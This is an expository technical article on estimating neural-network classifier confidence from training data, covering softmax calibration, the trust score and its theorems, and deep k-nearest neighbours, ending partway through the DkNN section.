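# Trust scores and deep k-nearest neighbours: estimating a neural network's confidence from its training data

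## Estimating a classifier's confidence from its training data

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, and most of these give each answer a number that looks like the probability that the answer is right. This number is often misleading. One way to check it is to find the labelled training examples that most resemble the new input and see whether their labels agree with the network's answer. Two 2018 papers founded this approach for deep networks. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the trust score, a ratio of the input's distances to the classes. Papernot and McDaniel introduced deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), which looks up similar training examples at every layer of the network.

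### From input to softmax confidence

A neural network transforms its input in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights that training has set, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for a given input is the input's representation at that layer. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels enters as 3,072 numbers; the last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, might turn these into a few hundred. From that representation the final layer computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

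$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its softmax confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the softmax confidence is 0.67. Raising the top logit from 2 to 4 increases the confidence to 0.94.

This steepness is one reason the number can be high on wrong answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got an average softmax confidence of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, their network misclassified about 5% of the test pictures, and its average confidence on those mistakes was 80%.

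Training also contributes. The usual training loss, the negative log-likelihood, penalises a network for giving the right class a low probability. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident about them. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same test data rose, because the network's probabilities got worse even as its accuracy improved.

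The reason that matters most for methods based on neighbours is geometric. According to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a typical network's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the decision boundary, the surface that separates one class from another, and not on how far it lies from the training data. An input unlike anything in the training set may also lie far from the boundary, and it then receives a high confidence.

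### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour method stores labelled examples and, for each new input, finds the k stored examples closest to it. For classification, it takes the most common label among them. For regression, which means predicting a number, it averages their numbers.

Suppose that each picture's representation is a single number. The store holds three cats, at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5, and two dogs, at 4.0 and 5.0. A new picture is at 3.0. With k = 3, its neighbours are the cat at 2.5, the dog at 4.0 and the cat at 1.5, so the method classifies it as a cat. If these three animals weigh 5, 20 and 4 kilograms, regression predicts their average weight, 9.7 kilograms. Regression can also use the labels. If each cat counts as 1 and each dog as 0, the average is two thirds, a crude measure of support for "cat".

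If a neural network had classified this picture as a dog, two of its three neighbours would have a different label, which is a reason for doubt. The distances add information that the votes don't contain. A picture at 40 would also get a two-thirds vote, this time for "dog", although the closest stored example is 35 units away. The difference between divided votes and long distances corresponds roughly to a standard distinction. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), sets it out at the start. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more examples would not remove it, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more examples could reduce it. Divided votes among close neighbours suggest aleatoric uncertainty, and long distances suggest epistemic uncertainty.

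These methods need distances that reflect how similar two inputs are, and distances between raw pixels often don't. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left changes a large share of the pixel values, while pictures of a cat and a dog on the same green lawn may have similar pixel values. Training teaches a network to represent inputs in a way that lets its final layer separate the classes, so pictures of one class tend to be close together in the later layers. Jiang and colleagues could measure distance on the raw inputs or at any layer, and found that later layers generally worked better. They also found that high-dimensional spaces were harder to work with, and this difficulty has grown as networks have become larger. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, estimate that the activations of modern networks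 easily exceed a million dimensions, and they compress these activations before comparing them.

A learned representation has a weakness that raw pixels do not, because it comes from the same network whose answer is in doubt. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the network keeps unlike inputs apart. If it maps an unfamiliar object into the middle of its cats, the object's neighbours will all be cats, and the lookup will support the mistake. Some methods constrain the network's layers to keep unlike inputs apart.

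### Four jobs for one score

A hospital that uses a classifier to read scans may need confidence scores for several purposes. If it sends the least certain tenth of the scans to a radiologist, the wrong predictions need to have the lowest scores. This is misclassification detection, and only the order of the scores matters. A doctor who weighs an 80% chance of disease against the risks of a biopsy needs calibration, which means that about 80% of the predictions given 80% confidence are right. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs for which no available answer is correct, such as a scan of the wrong organ. Finally, someone may alter a scan slightly to cause an error. Such adversarial examples are harder to detect than accidental errors because the attacker can also design the alteration to defeat the detector.

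Success at one of these jobs does not ensure success at another. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 twice, once normally and once with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training pictures into one another. The CutMix version was better at telling MNIST digits from CIFAR-100 pictures, but worse at separating its own right answers from its wrong ones. They recommend two scores, each with its own threshold, one to decide whether the input comes from the training distribution and the other to decide whether to trust the label. In their tests, using two scores instead of one helped clearly when the inputs from outside that distribution were very different from the training data, but only slightly when they were similar.

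Capelli and colleagues make much the same complaint, that methods for estimating confidence often fail on out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, but they reach the opposite design conclusion. They propose a single score, built from several layers, for all three detection problems. They report better results than existing methods, but only on two networks, so the evidence for a single score is still rather limited.

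### Measuring a score

Ranking and calibration are the easiest of these tasks to confuse because both concern ordinary inputs. The invented example below has four predictions and two candidate scores.

| Prediction | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Score A ranks the predictions perfectly, since both correct ones score higher than both wrong ones. But it is badly off as a probability, because it averages 0.975 when only half the predictions are correct. Score B's average matches the accuracy, but it is useless for finding the mistakes.

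The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Score A has an AUROC of 100%, and score B has 50%, the same as guessing. Another measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), assumes that the user can discard doubtful predictions. Coverage is the share of predictions kept, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. With score A, the risk is zero at 50% coverage, one third at 75% and one half at 100%. The AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better.

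For calibration, a reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal; score A would appear as one point at a confidence of 0.975 and an accuracy of 0.5, far below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

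Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Score A has an ECE of 0.475 and score B an ECE of zero.

Real networks show the same separation. The CIFAR-10 network that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested averaged 80% confidence on its wrong answers, but it still reached an AUROC of 93% because its confidence on right answers was usually higher. The noise that scored 91% on the digit network was also fairly easy to tell from real digits, with an AUROC of 90%. Softmax confidence is therefore a serious competitor to any neighbour-based score for ranking, even if it is a poor estimate of probability.

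Calibration can improve a great deal without any new information about which answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26% by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data and leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Jiang and colleagues object that such techniques also preserve the ranking of the scores, so a classifier that ranks badly will still rank badly after calibration. For temperature scaling this is strictly true only with two classes, because with more the order of two inputs can change. The objection still largely holds, so a low ECE is not evidence that a score can be used to find mistakes.

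AUROC can be misleadingly high when errors are rare. In the same CIFAR-10 test, Hendrycks and Gimpel also computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged predictions are wrong. It was 43%, against 5% for random flagging, a large gain that still implies many false alarms. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and it also tends to be small when errors are rare. One network tested by Guo and colleagues had an ECE of 0.44% on photographs of house numbers before any correction, but it misclassified only about 2% of them.

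It is no longer safe to assume that neural networks are overconfident, as they were in 2017. Gillis and Trappenberg, relying on a 2021 study, write that without correction, modern networks are often better calibrated than older ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that calibration has worsened again among recent networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this time because their confidence is too low. A ConvNeXt network with 86.2% accuracy had an ECE of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of 0.038. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) describes the evidence as conflicting and finds disagreement even over the meaning of terms such as "calibration". It seems best to measure each network's calibration rather than assume that it is overconfident or underconfident.

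### Families of confidence estimate

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) sorted the methods that improve on raw softmax confidence into three groups, and this grouping is still useful.

Recalibration fits a correction to the network's outputs using held-out labelled data. Temperature scaling is the standard example. Gillis and Trappenberg say it adds almost no computation and works well on familiar data, but warn that a recalibrated network can still assign high confidence to wrong predictions when the kind of input changes.

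Ensembles and Bayesian networks draw on several versions of the model. A deep ensemble trains several networks, commonly five, from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Confidence falls when those predictions differ. A Bayesian network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that needs less computation, switches off random units at prediction time and repeats the calculation. In the survey, deep ensembles are the benchmark and rank ahead of the Bayesian approximations. These approximations tend to explore the area around one solution, while an ensemble finds several. An ensemble of five needs five times the training and five times the computation per prediction, and according to the survey, part of its advantage disappears when researchers calibrate the individual networks properly.

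Jha and colleagues place the trust score and DkNN in the remaining group, which consults the training set. The 2026 survey covers this group only briefly. It lists the trust score among methods for declining to answer, and notes that it requires a "reference set" (the labelled examples in which the neighbours are looked up). It gives much more space to closely related methods that keep a summary of the training data instead of the examples. One measures the distance from an input's representation to a central point for each class, and another fits a smooth density to the training representations. Gillis and Trappenberg rate these methods level with deep ensembles for out-of-distribution detection, with about as much computation as a single network. Their ratings are three-level judgements drawn from studies with different networks and datasets, and they add that the results are sensitive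 to how the network is trained. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) likewise describes estimators that work on a network's final representations or logits as highly competitive at detecting unfamiliar classes, and includes one that examines the ten nearest neighbours of each input.

These favourable assessments concern out-of-distribution inputs. They don't establish whether neighbours also help detect ordinary mistakes or produce calibrated probabilities, tasks for which softmax confidence and temperature scaling take little computation and are hard to beat. Conformal prediction, which the survey places alongside the main families, can use any of these scores to return a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, provided that the data used to set it up and the new inputs are statistically interchangeable. A score that looks up individual neighbours also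 requires labelled examples, or their stored representations, to be available whenever the network makes a prediction.

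## The trust score

A year before the trust score appeared, *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (Mandelbaum and Weinshall, 2017) proposed a score in which an input's nearest training examples vote on the predicted class, with closer examples counting for more. Jiang and colleagues replaced the vote with a ratio of two distances, and removed outliers from the training data first. They also proved a guarantee for their score, although it is narrower than the word "trust" suggests.

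### Weighted votes

The 2017 score uses representations from the penultimate layer. For a new input $x$, it takes the $k$ training examples with the closest representations and gives each one a weight that falls exponentially with its distance $d_j$. The score is the share of the total weight that belongs to examples with the predicted label $\hat{y}$:

$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_{j:\, y_j = \hat{y}} e^{-d_j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-d_j}}$$

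In the earlier example with cats and dogs, the picture at 3.0 has a cat at distance 0.5, a dog at 1.0 and another cat at 1.5. Their weights are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. If the network predicts "cat", the score is 0.69, and if it predicts "dog", the score is 0.31. An unweighted vote would give 0.67 and 0.33, so the weights make little difference here. Mandelbaum and Weinshall also found that a simple count of agreeing neighbours performed about as well.

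The weights do not help with unfamiliar inputs. The picture at 40 is 35, 36 and 37.5 away from its three nearest examples, and its score for "dog" is 0.94. A picture at 400 would get the same score. Moving the picture further out adds the same amount to every distance, which multiplies every weight by the same factor, and that factor cancels in the score.

Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested the score on CIFAR-100, on STL-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They compared it with softmax confidence and with the entropy of the network's output, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. Of these two baselines, entropy usually performed better.

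They also varied the training. Some networks had ordinary training. Others had an extra penalty, the distance loss, on the representations of pairs of training examples:

$$L_{\text{dist}}(x_i, x_j) = \begin{cases} \lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert & \text{if the classes are the same}\\ \max\bigl(0,\ 25-\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert\bigr) & \text{if they differ}\end{cases}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the representation of $x$. The penalty pulls examples of the same class together and pushes examples of different classes apart until they are at least 25 units from each other. A third group of networks had adversarial training, which alters each training picture slightly in the direction that increases the network's loss and trains on both the original and the altered picture. The table gives the AUROC for detecting misclassifications, in per cent.

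| Training | Score | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Entropy | 83.3 | 80.6 | 91.6 |
| Ordinary | Distance score | 78.9 | 79.8 | 91.6 |
| Distance loss | Entropy | 83.7 | 78.6 | 90.7 |
| Distance loss | Distance score | 85.3 | 82.4 | 92.5 |
| Adversarial | Entropy | 85.1 | 81.6 | 91.8 |
| Adversarial | Distance score | 84.3 | 86.3 | 92.5 |

On ordinary networks the distance score never beat entropy. It did on all three datasets after training with the distance loss, but adversarial training improved entropy as well, so it seems fairest to compare the best result for each score. On that comparison, the distance score is ahead by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100, 4.7 on STL-10 and 0.7 on SVHN. Only the STL-10 gain is large. The pattern was similar when a network trained on STL-10 had to tell STL-10 pictures from SVHN pictures. With ordinary training, the distance score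 reached 79.8% and entropy 81.0%. Adversarial training raised these to 90.1% and 87.0%. In these tests, someone who couldn't retrain an ordinary network would therefore have gained nothing by using the distance score instead of entropy.

There was one exception, which Mandelbaum and Weinshall called surprising. They took the predictions of one network and looked up the neighbours in the representation of a second network, trained with the distance loss. With an ordinary first network, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose to 87.6%, compared with 84.4% for the entropy of a pair of ordinary networks. They did not explain the effect. It occurs possibly because the second network does not share all the mistakes of the first, and so is less likely to put the same unfamiliar object among the cats. This method needs two networks as well as the stored examples, although Mandelbaum and Weinshall could cut the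 memory for those examples to 5% of its original size without making the score worse.

### Filtering and the ratio

When $k$ is small, all of an input's neighbours may have the predicted label, and the 2017 score is then exactly 1, however close another class is. The trust score avoids this by measuring the distance to each class separately. A single mislabelled or unusual example could then distort the distance to its class, so Jiang and colleagues first filter the training data.

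Their Algorithm 1 works on one class at a time. Let $X$ be the class's $n$ training examples. For each example $x$, the algorithm finds the radius $r_k(x)$ of the smallest ball around $x$ that contains $k$ of them:

$$r_k(x) = \inf\{r > 0 : |B(x,r) \cap X| \ge k\}$$

A large radius means that the example lies in a sparse region. The algorithm then picks the smallest cutoff $\varepsilon$ that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the radii exceed, and keeps the examples within it:

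$$\varepsilon = \inf\bigl\{r > 0 : |\{x \in X : r_k(x) > r\}| \le \alpha n\bigr\}, \qquad \hat{H}_\alpha = \{x \in X : r_k(x) \le \varepsilon\}$$

With 1,000 cats, $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, it computes 1,000 radii and drops the 50 cats with the largest.

Algorithm 2 computes the score. Write $\hat{H}_c$ for the examples of class $c$ that survive the filter, $h(x)$ for the classifier's prediction, and $d(x, \hat{H}_c)$ for the distance from $x$ to the nearest of those examples. The trust score is

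$$\xi(h,x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq h(x)} d(x, \hat{H}_c)}{d(x, \hat{H}_{h(x)})}$$

A score of 1 means that the predicted class and the nearest other class are equally far from the input. If the score is below 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier using the filtered examples would have chosen a different class.

Suppose the nearest example of another class is at a distance of 1.0 from the input. An outlier of the predicted class is at 0.5, and the nearest example in the core of that class is at 2.0. Without filtering, the score is 1.0 / 0.5 = 2.0, which supports the prediction. If the filter removes the outlier but keeps the other class's nearest example, the score is 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5, which casts doubt on the prediction.

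The filter works well against isolated labelling errors. A dog labelled "cat" usually lies among the dogs, far from most cats, so it has a large radius. But a small group of unusual cats, such as hairless ones, may also lie far from the rest, and the filter can remove them too. New pictures of hairless cats would then get low scores even when the network classifies them correctly. Jiang and colleagues choose $\alpha$, which affects this trade-off, by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out parts of the training data. They keep $k$ at 10 and report that the score was not very sensitive to either setting.

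The code that Google (2018) released differs slightly from the formula. It filters only if the user asks for it, and it measures the distance to the second-nearest example of each class, which gives some protection against outliers. In the example above, the second-nearest member of the predicted class belongs to the core, so a single outlier would have no effect even without the filter, though two outliers close together would still distort the score.

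The ratio is older than the trust score. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) uses its inverse, with the distance to the same class on top, to measure how badly a label fits. Its example is a sample of 25 irises from two species, with sepal length as the only measurement. One flower has a length of 6.8, while the nearest flower of its true species has 6.7 and the nearest of the other species 5.5, so the trust score for the correct label would be 1.3 / 0.1 = 13. Such a score is hard to interpret without knowing what ratios are normal for the data. About two thirds of the flowers in this sample had an even better ratio, most of them because another flower of the same species had exactly the same length.

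Dividing the distances has two advantages over using exponential weights. Multiplying all distances by ten changes the 2017 score but not the trust score. The trust score also approaches 1 for inputs that are very far from everything, because the two distances keep growing while the difference between them can't exceed the greatest distance between stored examples. The picture at 40 gets 37.5 / 35 = 1.07 for "dog", and the one at 400 gets 1.01. These low scores suggest doubt, but they still rank above a familiar input's score of 0.5, and an ordinary picture halfway between two classes also scores about 1.

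The method works with any classifier, not just a neural network, because it needs only the predicted label, labelled examples and a space in which to measure distance. If that space is the raw data, the distances depend on the units. Seldon's *TrustScores*, the documentation of a later implementation, warns that nearest-neighbour methods may be unsuitable when features have very different scales. If one column holds annual income and another holds age, income will determine nearly every distance unless the user rescales it.

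### What the theorems guarantee

Jiang and colleagues prove four theorems. The first three concern the filter, and ask how closely the surviving examples match the region where a class is truly dense. Let $f$ be the probability density of a class. Its $\alpha$-high-density set is the region where the density is at least some level $\lambda_\alpha$, chosen so that the region contains a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the probability:

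$$H_\alpha(f) = \{x : f(x) \ge \lambda_\alpha\}$$

The theorems measure error by the Hausdorff distance $d_H$, the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. It is large if the filter leaves in an example far from the dense region, or if part of the dense region is far from every surviving example.

Theorem 1 covers data that fill all $D$ dimensions of their space. With high probability,

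$$d_H\bigl(H_\alpha, \hat{H}_\alpha\bigr) \le C\left(n^{-1/(2D)} + (\log n)^{1/(2\beta)}\, k^{-1/(2\beta)}\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\beta$ describes how the density changes near the edge of the region. The theorem assumes that the density changes neither too abruptly nor too gently there, and that the region is nowhere arbitrarily thin. The error goes to zero as $n$ grows, provided that $k$ grows with it at a suitable rate.

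Because of the exponent $1/(2D)$, halving the first term takes $4^D$ times as many examples, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions and about a trillion times as many in twenty. A small colour picture has 3,072 dimensions, so judging by this bound alone, the method would need far too many examples to work on images.

Real data often vary in far fewer ways than they have dimensions. A photograph of a teapot has thousands of pixel values, but if only the viewpoint changes, two or three angles determine them all. The photographs then lie on a smooth lower-dimensional surface, called a manifold. Theorem 2 shows that if the data lie on a manifold of dimension $d$, the first term becomes $n^{-1/(2d)}$ and the rate no longer depends on $D$. The algorithm stays the same, and the user doesn't need to know $d$ or the manifold.

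Theorem 3 extends this to data that lie mostly on a manifold, with a fraction $\eta$ of noise spread through all $D$ dimensions. The rate still depends only on $d$, but the filter must remove more than the noise, so $\alpha$ has to exceed $\eta$. What it recovers is the dense region of the clean data, at the level

$$\tilde{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha - \eta}{1 - \eta}$$

If 5% of the examples are noise and the filter removes 10%, then $\tilde{\alpha}$ is about 0.053. Half of the removed examples are noise and the other half come from the sparse edge of the real class.

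Theorem 4 is about the trust score itself, and it compares the classifier with the Bayes-optimal classifier $h^*$, which always chooses the most probable label for the given input. It needs an assumption about the geometry of the classes. Let $M_i$ be the true dense region of class $i$. For some margin $\gamma$, every input $x$ and every pair of classes must satisfy

$$\frac{d(x, M_i)}{d(x, M_j)} < 1 - \gamma \quad \Rightarrow \quad P(y = i \mid x) > P(y = j \mid x)$$

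In words, an input that is clearly closer to one class than to another must also be more likely to belong to it.

Now let $a$ be the distance from $x$ to the true region of the predicted class, $b$ the distance to the nearest other region, and $\epsilon_n$ the largest error in any estimated region. Each measured distance can be wrong by at most $\epsilon_n$, so the trust score is at least $(b - \epsilon_n)/(a + \epsilon_n)$. Rearranging this, and doing the same for the inverse of the score, gives the two halves of the theorem:

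$$\xi < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon_n}{a + \epsilon_n}\left(\frac{b}{a} + 1\right) \ \Rightarrow\ h(x) \neq h^*(x)$$

$$\frac{1}{\xi} < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon_n}{b + \epsilon_n}\left(\frac{a}{b} + 1\right) \ \Rightarrow\ h(x) = h^*(x)$$

With enough data, the terms in $\epsilon_n$ vanish. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, a score below 0.8 then means that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one, and a score above 1.25 means that it agrees. For scores in between, the theorem guarantees neither. For large enough $n$, both guarantees hold with high probability for all inputs and all classifiers at once. In the worked example, where $a$ is 2.0 and $b$ is 1.0, an error of 0.1 would reduce the lower threshold from 0.80 to 0.73, and the filtered score of 0.5 would still be below it.

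A network can agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier and still be wrong. Suppose 60% of the pictures with a certain blurred appearance show cats and the rest show dogs. The Bayes-optimal label is "cat", so a network that predicts "cat" for all of them agrees with it, but 40% of these predictions are wrong. Even a very high trust score does not rule out such errors. Jiang and colleagues state that the theorem concerns whether a classifier makes an unreasonable decision, and does not guarantee that the score predicts misclassification.

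The theorem also depends heavily on its assumption about geometry, which comes close to stating that a nearest-region classifier is Bayes-optimal outside the margin. The theorem adds that a finite, noisy sample is enough to find the regions. Whether the assumption holds depends on the space. Raw pixels may violate it, and so may a representation in which the network has put an unfamiliar kind of dog among the cats. Very unequal class sizes can also violate it, since a patient whose test results are slightly closer to those of a rare disease may still be much more likely to be healthy.

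### Results on small datasets

The first experiments used a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection used mainly for testing on tabular data. Jiang and colleagues randomly split each dataset in half, used one half as the reference set and the other for evaluation, and repeated this many times. They sorted the test examples by score and plotted the classifier's accuracy on the examples above each percentile. They then reversed the order to see how many of the lowest-scoring predictions were wrong. The trust score gave higher curves than the classifier's own confidence across the datasets and classifiers.

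The trust score also beat a second baseline, the ratio of the distances to the closest and second-closest classes, which ignores the classifier's prediction. If an input lies 0.1 from the cats and 5 from the dogs, this baseline is 0.02, which marks an easy case. The trust score is 50 if the prediction is "cat" and 0.02 if it is "dog". Much of the trust score's value thus comes from checking the predicted label against the neighbours, and not only from detecting inputs that lie between classes.

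The trust score's advantage over the network's own confidence shrank as the classifier improved. Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network on a small dataset of handwritten digits for progressively longer and measured both scores at each stage. The trust score stayed ahead, but they conclude that it adds less when the model is better.

This result may simply mean that on some datasets nearest neighbours classify better than the model under test, in which case disagreement with them will expose many of the model's mistakes. Two conference reviewers of Jiang and colleagues' paper raised related points. One asked how the score's performance related to that of the modified nearest-neighbour classifier behind it. The other noted that with two classes, a score that beats the model's confidence could be used to improve the model's accuracy, presumably by switching the label whenever the prediction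 is more likely wrong than right. The nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy would help to settle this, but the published text does not give it.

A later test fits this reading fairly well. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the trust score with the classifier's own confidence on three UCI datasets. With logistic regression, the trust score had the higher AUROC on two of the three datasets. With a random forest or a neural network, it had the higher AUROC in only one of the six combinations of dataset and classifier. It did better in the paper's tests on images.

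### Results on images

Jiang and colleagues then tested the trust score on four image datasets. They used VGG-16, a 16-layer network, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and smaller networks for the other two. The error counts and numbers of examples per class below are calculated from the published accuracies and dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Test accuracy | Errors on the test set | Training examples per class |
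|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.07% | 93 | 6,000 |
| SVHN | 95.45% | about 1,180 | about 7,300 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.56% | 644 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.48% | 2,952 | 500 |

They measured distances in three spaces: the logits, the layer before them, and that same layer after principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The layer has 128 dimensions in the MNIST network and 512 in the others, and PCA reduced these to 20. To save time they skipped the filter, setting $\alpha$ to zero, and found that choosing $\alpha$ by cross-validation did not improve the results. Theorem 4 requires $\alpha$ to be greater than the share of noise, so it doesn't strictly cover these runs.

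The trust score's gains largely disappeared on high-dimensional datasets. Jiang and colleagues write that it may bring "little or no improvement" there over the network's own confidence. They call the CIFAR-100 outcome "essentially a negative result" and show its curves only in the appendix. A shortage of mistakes can't explain this, because CIFAR-100 had by far the most mistakes of the datasets tested.

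The abstract describes the trust score as "consistently outperforming" the classifier's confidence and many other baselines, but the experiments section describes only two baselines. The abstract also doesn't mention dimension. The conclusion restricts the claim to "low to mid dimensional datasets", which reflects the experimental results more accurately.

High dimension may not be the whole explanation. The logits of a CIFAR-10 network have only ten dimensions, and the PCA version of the earlier layer has twenty, about as many as an ordinary table of data. If high dimension were the main obstacle, the trust score should have worked clearly better in these spaces than in the 512-dimensional layer, but Jiang and colleagues saw little difference. It seems at least as likely that the neighbours added little information, because the network computes its softmax confidence from these same last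 layers and all the scores therefore drew on nearly the same information. That would also fit the results of Mandelbaum and Weinshall, whose score brought no improvement on ordinary networks. CIFAR-100 poses further difficulties because it has only 500 examples per class and 99 rival classes, any of which may happen to have an example nearby. The experiments do not separate these causes.

This lack of difference is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's discussion of related work that later layers generally work better. Both could be true if that claim compares late layers with early ones or with raw inputs, since the spaces listed for the image experiments all come from the end of the network. A late layer is therefore a reasonable default, and the choice among the last few probably matters less.

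### Objections to the word "trust"

The reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Jiang and colleagues' paper, disagreed about what the score means. One praised the theory and said the analysis appeared correct. Another found the experiments persuasive but could not follow all the proofs. The most critical reviewer objected to the name. That reviewer quoted a definition of trust as a person's attitude towards an agent in an uncertain situation, but the paper never considers the person who will use the score.

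The trust score can be any positive number, so a doctor who sees a score of 1.7 has no way of knowing whether that is good. The percentiles used in the experiments are easier to read, but a reviewer pointed out that a prediction at the 90th percentile does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. If a classifier is 99% accurate, even a prediction at the 20th percentile is probably correct. The trust score only ranks predictions, and later methods such as density-aware calibration add the step of turning neighbour distances into calibrated probabilities.

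The reviewer also found it strange that the percentiles seemed to come from the test set, and suggested using the training set instead. A hospital must decide which scans to send to a radiologist before it has seen all the scans it will ever receive, so it needs a threshold fixed in advance. But the training examples are a poor source for that threshold, because each one is also in the reference set, at distance zero from itself, and its trust score would be infinite whenever the classifier gets it right. A separate set of labelled examples avoids this problem but requires more labelled data.

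## Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look up an input's neighbours at every layer of the network and count how many have a label other than the candidate label. They compare that count with the counts for held-out labelled examples to decide whether it is normal. The method makes its own prediction, which can override the network's, and attaches two numbers to it, credibility and conformal confidence. Both lie between 0 and 1, but neither is the probability that the prediction is right.

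### Counting neighbours at every layer

The method starts with a network trained in the ordinary way. It runs every training example through the network once and stores the representation from each layer together with the example's label. It then runs each new input through the network and finds, at each layer, the $k$ training examples whose representations are most similar to the input's.

The early layers make this search slow because their representations are large. Judging by its published design, the first layer of the network that Papernot and McDaniel used for house numbers turns each picture into 16,384 numbers. Papernot and McDaniel therefore use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts representations into buckets so that similar ones tend to land in the same bucket. The search then compares the new input only with the examples that share a bucket with it. This is much faster than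 comparing it with every stored example, but it can miss a true neighbour that shares no bucket with the input. The search uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two representations, so doubling every number in a representation leaves its neighbours unchanged.

Let $\Omega_\lambda$ be the list of labels found at layer $\lambda$ of a network with $l$ layers. The nonconformity of input $x$ with candidate label $j$ is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label:

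$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \bigl|\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}\bigr|$$

To judge whether a count is high, the method needs a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in training. It computes the nonconformity of each of these with its true label and collects the results in a list $A$. The p-value of label $j$ is the share of calibration examples that fit their true label no better than $x$ fits $j$:

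$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}$$

DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the credibility, and one minus the second-largest p-value is the conformal confidence.

Suppose a network has three layers and $k$ is 5, and a new picture has these neighbours:

| Layer | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 4 |
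| Total | 8 | 7 |

The nonconformity is 7 for "cat" and 8 for "dog". Suppose also that the ten calibration examples have nonconformities of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Two of these are at least 7, so the p-value of "cat" is 0.2. Only one is at least 8, so the p-value of "dog" is 0.1. DkNN predicts "cat" with a credibility of 0.2 and a conformal confidence of 0.9.

The network would probably have predicted "dog", since most of the neighbours at its last layer are dogs, but the first two layers give another label more votes overall. Papernot and Frosst, in their later explanation of the method, *How to know when machine learning does not know*, write that such disagreements typically occur when the network's prediction is wrong or uncertain. The calibration set has almost no influence on which label wins, because a label with fewer disagreeing neighbours never has a smaller p-value. The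 label with the most votes therefore wins unless two p-values are tied.

A conformal confidence of 0.9 is surprisingly high for a vote of eight to seven. It measures only how badly "dog" fits, and "cat" fits almost as badly. If no calibration example had a nonconformity above 5, both p-values would be zero, and the conformal confidence would be 1 with a credibility of 0. Papernot and McDaniel measured high conformal confidence on a large majority of their inputs and based their evaluation on credibility instead.

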